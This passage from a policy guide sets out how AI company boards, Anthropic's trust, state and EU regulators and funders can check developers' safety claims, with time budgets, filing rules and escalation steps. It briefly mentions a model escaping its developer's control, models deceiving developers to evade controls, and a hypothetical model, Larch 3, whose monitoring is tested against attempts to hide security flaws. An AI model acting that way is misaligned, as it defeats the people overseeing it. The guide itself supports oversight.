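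The agreement required that, within a year, a second director serve only on the nonprofit's board. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, who attends the company's board as a non-voting observer. This appears to meet the condition in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), which calls for two such directors, including Kolter. California's text refers to "at least one current NFP [nonprofit] director", which could mean someone already on the board in 2025. An overseer who copied both promises into a register would notice the difference and could ask the attorney general whether Christiano counts.

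At a minimum, the committee should insist on four documents:

- a dated list of planned releases and of the models that staff already use
- a one-page claim for each main risk, with the list of planned tests and their outcomes
- an incident log, directly from the people who record the incidents
- the contract that defines the committee's right of approval, because OpenAI has not said publicly which decisions count as "safety and security"

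### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's trust has more power over directors than over models. It can appoint and remove four of the company's seven directors. The founders hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the choice of the other three directors. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from the company's prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Kevin Frazier, who directs a law and AI programme at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement to refer the release of a dangerous model even to the board.

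The trust can also require an outside review of a risk report. Anthropic added this power to its policy on 29 April 2026 and kept it in the July version. Under that version, the company will arrange a public or private review of all or part of any report at the trust's request. The trust must approve the reviewers.

There is no public evidence that the trust has used this power. It had not done so when the August report appeared, and METR's two later reviews of that report seem to have come about in other ways. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclose that Anthropic could have vetoed their October review. The policy lets a formal reviewer publish anything that is not confidential, so theirs was probably not a formal review. METR did the November review as part of its wider study of AI acceleration.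 The trust could have asked for a private review without outsiders learning of it.

The trust's position has been stronger since November, when Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold for automated research. The policy requires outside review only for significantly redacted reports on "highly capable" models, which it defines by that threshold. Anthropic could argue that it was talking about future models, so trustees should ask it in writing, before the next report is due in mid-February 2027, whether it now counts any of its models as highly capable. The trust can decide that the redactions are significant even if the chief executive disagrees. Reviewers would get the report within a week of the trust receiving it and have 30 days to comment, so the trustees could have an independent opinion by late March.

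Anthropic sends the trust each risk report with the internal feedback on it, and briefs the trustees regularly. The policy also provides for quarterly updates to the board on possible breaches, but does not mention the trust as a recipient. Trustees should ask for these updates too, along with a comparison of the public and private reports with the differences marked, and an up-to-date register of commitments. In October the trust appointed Chris Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). At least one trustee is therefore probably used to judging whether data support a conclusion.

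If a check fails, the trust can order a review, replace directors or speak publicly. Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026) ends with a commentary from the trust, and the company plans to publish the report annually, so the trust already has a place to speak publicly. Its power to order reviews is less secure than its power over directors, because the board needs only to consult the trust before removing the review power from the policy. The trust could respond by replacing most of the board.

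### The committees due under the White House accord

Six developers signed the White House accord on 29 September 2026: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's AI company, now part of SpaceX. Under the accord, each company should have controls on its models, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of directors (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The committee should receive reports from the auditors and the teams that run the controls. Directors would then depend less on the chief executive for information than OpenAI's did in 2023.

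*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates the companies have since agreed on. By 31 December 2026, each should have formed the internal team, hired the auditor and announced a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each should have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim" to hold a committee meeting to review compliance. They have set no date for the auditors to finish.

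The companies' commitments are voluntary. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it created no new regulatory requirements, so a company that misses a deadline probably hasn't broken the law. Anyone can still check whether the companies met their deadlines. For example, a regulator or funder could write to all six on 1 February to ask who their auditor is, whether the committee has met and which directors sit on it.

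An auditor that starts at the end of December will have little to report a month later, so the committee should spend its first meeting on what the auditor will examine. It needs the draft contract, the list of controls and the new minimum standards to do this. Anthropic has linked the pledge to its work with METR and also names two other evaluators, SecureBio and Accenture. Anthropic's directors could ask which of the three is the auditor under the accord, and which controls none of them will examine.

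### A board's year

A member of a committee like OpenAI's could do the essential work in roughly 60 hours a year.

| When | Task | Hours per member |
|---|---|---|
| Every quarter | Read the incident log and changes to the register, then meet, partly without executives | 20 (4 × 5) |
| Before each major release, perhaps six a year | Read the one-page claims and ask for missing results | 18 (6 × 3) |
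| After each risk report, twice a year | Check the critical claims, compare the two versions and hear from staff | 14 (2 × 7) |
| Once a year | Agree on the assessor's questions and read the answers | 6 |
| Once a year | Rehearse an urgent decision to halt a release | 2 |

Anthropic's trustees don't approve releases, so they could manage with about 42 hours. A secretary would need perhaps another 100 hours to keep the register and number the claims in each report. The rehearsal is worth two hours because a committee may have to act over a weekend. Its members should know beforehand how many of them must agree, whom to call and how that person would stop the release.

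When a check fails, a committee often has less drastic options than halting the release, such as asking for one more test, limiting who uses the model, or approving the release for a month and then reviewing it. Directors could, for example, let staff keep using the invented model Larch 3 for ordinary code while the company repeats the tests on security code.

### What developers must file in California, New York and Brussels

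Three sets of rules now cover large developers' safety reports. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are state laws. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but a developer that signs it can use it to show compliance with the EU's binding AI Act.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | July 2025, with fines possible under the AI Act from August 2026 |
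| Published documents | A safety framework, and a report with each new model | A safety framework | Summaries, where needed to assess or reduce risk |
| Documents for the authority | Summaries of the risk from internal use, normally every three months | Incident reports | The full framework and a report on each model |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | The European Commission's AI Office |
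| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The state penalties are tiny for the largest companies. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, or about $1 million every eight minutes. If it earned that much every quarter for a year, the maximum European fine would be around $2 billion.

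SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and it prohibits large developers from misleading the public about whether they follow their own frameworks. It exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances, so an overseer may find a real misrepresentation that breaks no law. New York's attorney general will also be able to sue over false statements. Under the AI Act, the Commission can fine a developer for answering a formal request for information incorrectly, incompletely or misleadingly. A written request is therefore especially useful, because a vague answer can itself be an offence.

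None of the three sets of rules requires a minimum number of technical staff. California's reports go to an agency that deals mainly with disasters such as earthquakes and wildfires, and only the state's attorney general can seek penalties. The Commission's AI Office had about 125 staff in 2025, and many of them didn't work on safety. But it can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model.

Other small regulators get much less. The confidential reports under SB 53 are exempt from California's public records law, although the state may share incident reports with other agencies. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised summary of incidents every year. In the EU, a national authority investigating a high-risk product may ask the AI Office for information about the model inside it.

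A small regulator should at least obtain the developer's current and previous frameworks, the report on its latest model, any incident or internal-use reports it may lawfully see, and an explanation of the redactions. Under SB 53, a developer that redacts a published document must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as its reasons for secrecy allow. It must also keep the unredacted version for five years, so the attorney general could compare the two versions during that time.

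California's attorney general has extra rights over OpenAI under the 2025 agreement. Senior company staff must be available to meet the office every quarter, and members of a Foundation committee twice a year. The company must publish a report on progress towards its mission at least once a year. Disputes go to a San Francisco court. The office can hire experts at the Foundation's expense, but only to review certain major changes, such as a sale of control. It would have to use its own budget to have a safety claim assessed.

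Not For Private Gain suggests eight topics for OpenAI's annual report. A lay official could easily check several of them, such as when the safety committee delayed a release, how the company informed the committee of incidents, and what staff and money it received. The group asks for specific numbers so readers can follow them from year to year.

### Alleged breaches so far

The best-known allegation under SB 53 concerns GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that OpenAI had rated the model's hacking ability as High but had not applied the misalignment safeguards its framework required at that level. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that a model needed these safeguards only if it could also work autonomously for long periods. The case was still only an allegation when Not For Private Gain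 mentioned it in September.

The dispute was about how to read a sentence OpenAI had written. A regulator could have asked months earlier, "Does a High rating for hacking trigger these safeguards by itself?" and kept the answer in its register. Overseers should ask such questions about ambiguous promises before a model is close to triggering them.

Not For Private Gain considers OpenAI's May 2026 framework for complying with SB 53 and the EU code weaker than the company's older Preparedness Framework. In the older document, OpenAI works with third parties on tests, but in the new one it "may solicit and obtain input". The older framework also covers models that only staff use, while the new one mostly covers models released to outsiders. If a regulator copies a promise from the older document, OpenAI may be able to break it without breaking the law. The register therefore needs a column showing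 whether each promise is legally enforceable.

SB 53 defines a critical safety incident so narrowly that lawyers could argue for a long time about whether OpenAI had to report the attack on Hugging Face. A model's escape from its developer's control counts if it causes death or injury, which this escape apparently did not. Deceiving the developer to get around its controls also counts, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it. A regulator should ask for all serious incidents, including those a company thinks it doesn't have to report.

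The RAISE Act takes effect in January, so nobody can have broken it yet, and the Commission has been able to fine these developers for only four months. The lack of a long record of penalties is therefore weak evidence that developers are complying.

### Two generalists and 120 hours

Suppose that a state agency has a lawyer and a policy analyst who can spend 120 hours a year between them on two large developers. They could divide 2027 as follows:

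| When | Task | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| January | Build the commitments register from both developers' frameworks | 15 |
| Every month | Update the register and look for new reports and incidents | 30 (12 × 2.5) |
| March | Spot-check ten claims from the first developer's latest report | 20 |
| April and May | Choose one critical claim, hire an assessor and follow up the answer | 25 |
| September | Spot-check ten claims from the second developer's latest report | 20 |
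| Any time | Respond to an incident | 10 |

The register gets the most time, 45 hours, because the agency can keep it without anyone else's cooperation. It also helps the two officials decide which claims to check. Each round of spot checks includes four hours to number the claims with a language model's help, two to draw a sample and write to the developer, ten for the checks and four to write up the results. The lawyer could keep the register and the analyst could run the checks, with each reading the other's findings before the agency sends a letter.

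The spot checks depend on records that the agency may have no right to see. If Chaudhury's small study is a guide, the agency can settle only about two claims in ten from published material and will have to ask the developer for records to check the rest. If three of a report's 60 claims are false and the developer refuses half the requests at random, the chance that ten checks catch at least one false claim falls from 43% to about 23%. The real chance is probably lower, because a developer has most reason to refuse when its records contradict the claim. The officials should publish the number of refusals even if they can't compel the developer to answer.

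The agency should keep the assessor for one claim, preferably one that supports the overall risk rating and whose wording or test has changed since the last report. At the price assumed earlier, $30,000 for five claims, this would cost $6,000. Dropping the assessor and using the 25 hours for more checks would cover about 12 more claims per report. If every record were available, that would raise the chance of catching one of the three false claims from 43% to 75%. But the extra checks would only show whether claims match the records, not whether a test was too easy.

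If no incident has occurred by November, the officials can spend the ten spare hours on further checks. In the second year, they will also save most of the 15 hours they spent building the register.

### What a grant can buy

A foundation has no regulatory power over an AI developer, but US tax law gives it some rights to information. When a private foundation makes a grant to a company, the company must agree in writing to report annually on how it spent the money, let the foundation inspect the relevant accounts, and repay anything it spent on other purposes. If the reports stop, the foundation must withhold further payments. These rights cover only the grant, so they don't entitle the foundation to see the results of a safety test that somebody else funded.

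The foundation has to negotiate anything more before the first payment, and a small grant gives it little leverage. Losing $1 million would barely affect a company with Anthropic's revenue. Funders had more influence when developers were small. In 2017 the grantmaker Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI, then a nonprofit research lab, $30 million over three years, and Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. Today, a funder will have most influence over small laboratories, university projects and independent evaluators. It should ask a large developer for only one or two things that are easy to provide, such as a named contact and notice of serious incidents.

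The grant agreement should contain conditions that a stranger could confirm. "The grantee will maintain strong safety practices" invites an argument. A more useful clause for a small laboratory would be:

> By 1 June the grantee will send the foundation a one-page safety claim for each model built with this grant and a list of all planned tests with their outcomes. It will report any serious incident within ten working days. The foundation may show these documents to an assessor who has agreed to keep them confidential, and may announce publicly that a document is missing. If a document is more than 30 days late, the foundation will withhold the next payment until it arrives.

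For a $400,000 grant, the foundation could pay $100,000 on signing, $150,000 when these documents arrive, $100,000 once its assessor has had the agreed access and $50,000 after the final report. More than a third of the grant would still be unpaid when the assessor begins work. The payments should depend on whether the laboratory delivers the results, never on how good they are, because a laboratory that loses $150,000 when its model fails a test has a strong reason to make the test easier.

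A programme officer could oversee such a grant in about 12 hours a year: four to negotiate or renew the conditions, three at each of the two middle payments, and two for unexpected problems. An officer with 40 grants, four of them to AI developers, would need 48 hours a year for those four. At a minimum, the officer needs the documents in the clause above and the developer's published framework.

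Foundations can also invest. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, and Delaware law lets shareholders inspect board minutes and some other papers if they have a proper purpose, such as a credible suspicion of wrongdoing. The company can contest the request, so this may take months and require a good lawyer. Voting is less useful, because the founders hold a majority of the votes on most questions.

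A foundation may achieve more by paying for oversight than by attaching conditions to a grant. For example, it could pay one person to maintain a public register of the promises made by the six largest developers. Trustees, regulators and journalists could all use the register, and creating it would not require any developer's agreement.

### From a written question to formal powers

When a check fails, an overseer should usually begin with a written question and become more forceful only if the answers are poor.

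| Step | Board or trust | Small regulator | Funder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Ask in writing | Ask whoever signed the claim for the underlying record | Ask the developer for the record and request that it keep all related files | Ask under the grant's reporting clause |
| 2. Go higher | Take the question to the full board, with an assessor's opinion | Write to the board committee, with an assessor's opinion | Write to the chief executive and the board |
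| 3. Hold something back | Postpone approval, if the body has that power | Tell other agencies not to rely on the claim yet | Withhold the next payment |
| 4. Make a public statement | Use the trust's annual commentary or the company's annual report | Publish the question, the dates and any answer that is not confidential | Announce that a document is missing or wrong |
| 5. Use formal powers | Halt a release, order an outside review or replace directors | Seek a penalty or refer the case to whoever can | End the grant, recover misspent money and report any suspected breach to the authorities |

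The first letter should quote the claim with its page number, name the record that would settle the matter and set a deadline for the reply, perhaps ten working days away. It should not accuse anyone, because the explanation may be a typing error. If the developer corrects the claim, the overseer can record the correction in the register and stop there. If the developer sends a general reassurance, the overseer should repeat the question word for word, so that a later reader can see that the developer did not answer it.

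Overseers need to be careful about what they say publicly, because directors and trustees owe the company confidentiality and a regulator may be breaking the law if it publishes part of a protected report. They can usually still say that they asked a question on a certain date and were not satisfied with the reply. The statement should separate what the overseer knows from what it suspects. An overseer can easily defend saying "The company has not shown us the results of two planned tests", but probably not "The company is hiding dangerous results".

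An overseer should skip the early steps when waiting could do harm. If a release is two days away and an important result is missing, a committee that can halt the release should do so first and ask its questions during the delay. A company can release a model a week late, but it can't take back a model it has published for anyone to download. A regulator that learns of an immediate danger should contact the responsible authority that day.

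The committee should also state what would end the halt, or management may reasonably complain that no evidence would satisfy it. For Larch 3, the halt could end if the monitoring catches all of 60 new attempts to hide a security flaw across several files. If it missed one, the company could not claim with 95% confidence that its monitoring catches at least 95% of such attempts, and Larch 3 would be kept off security code.
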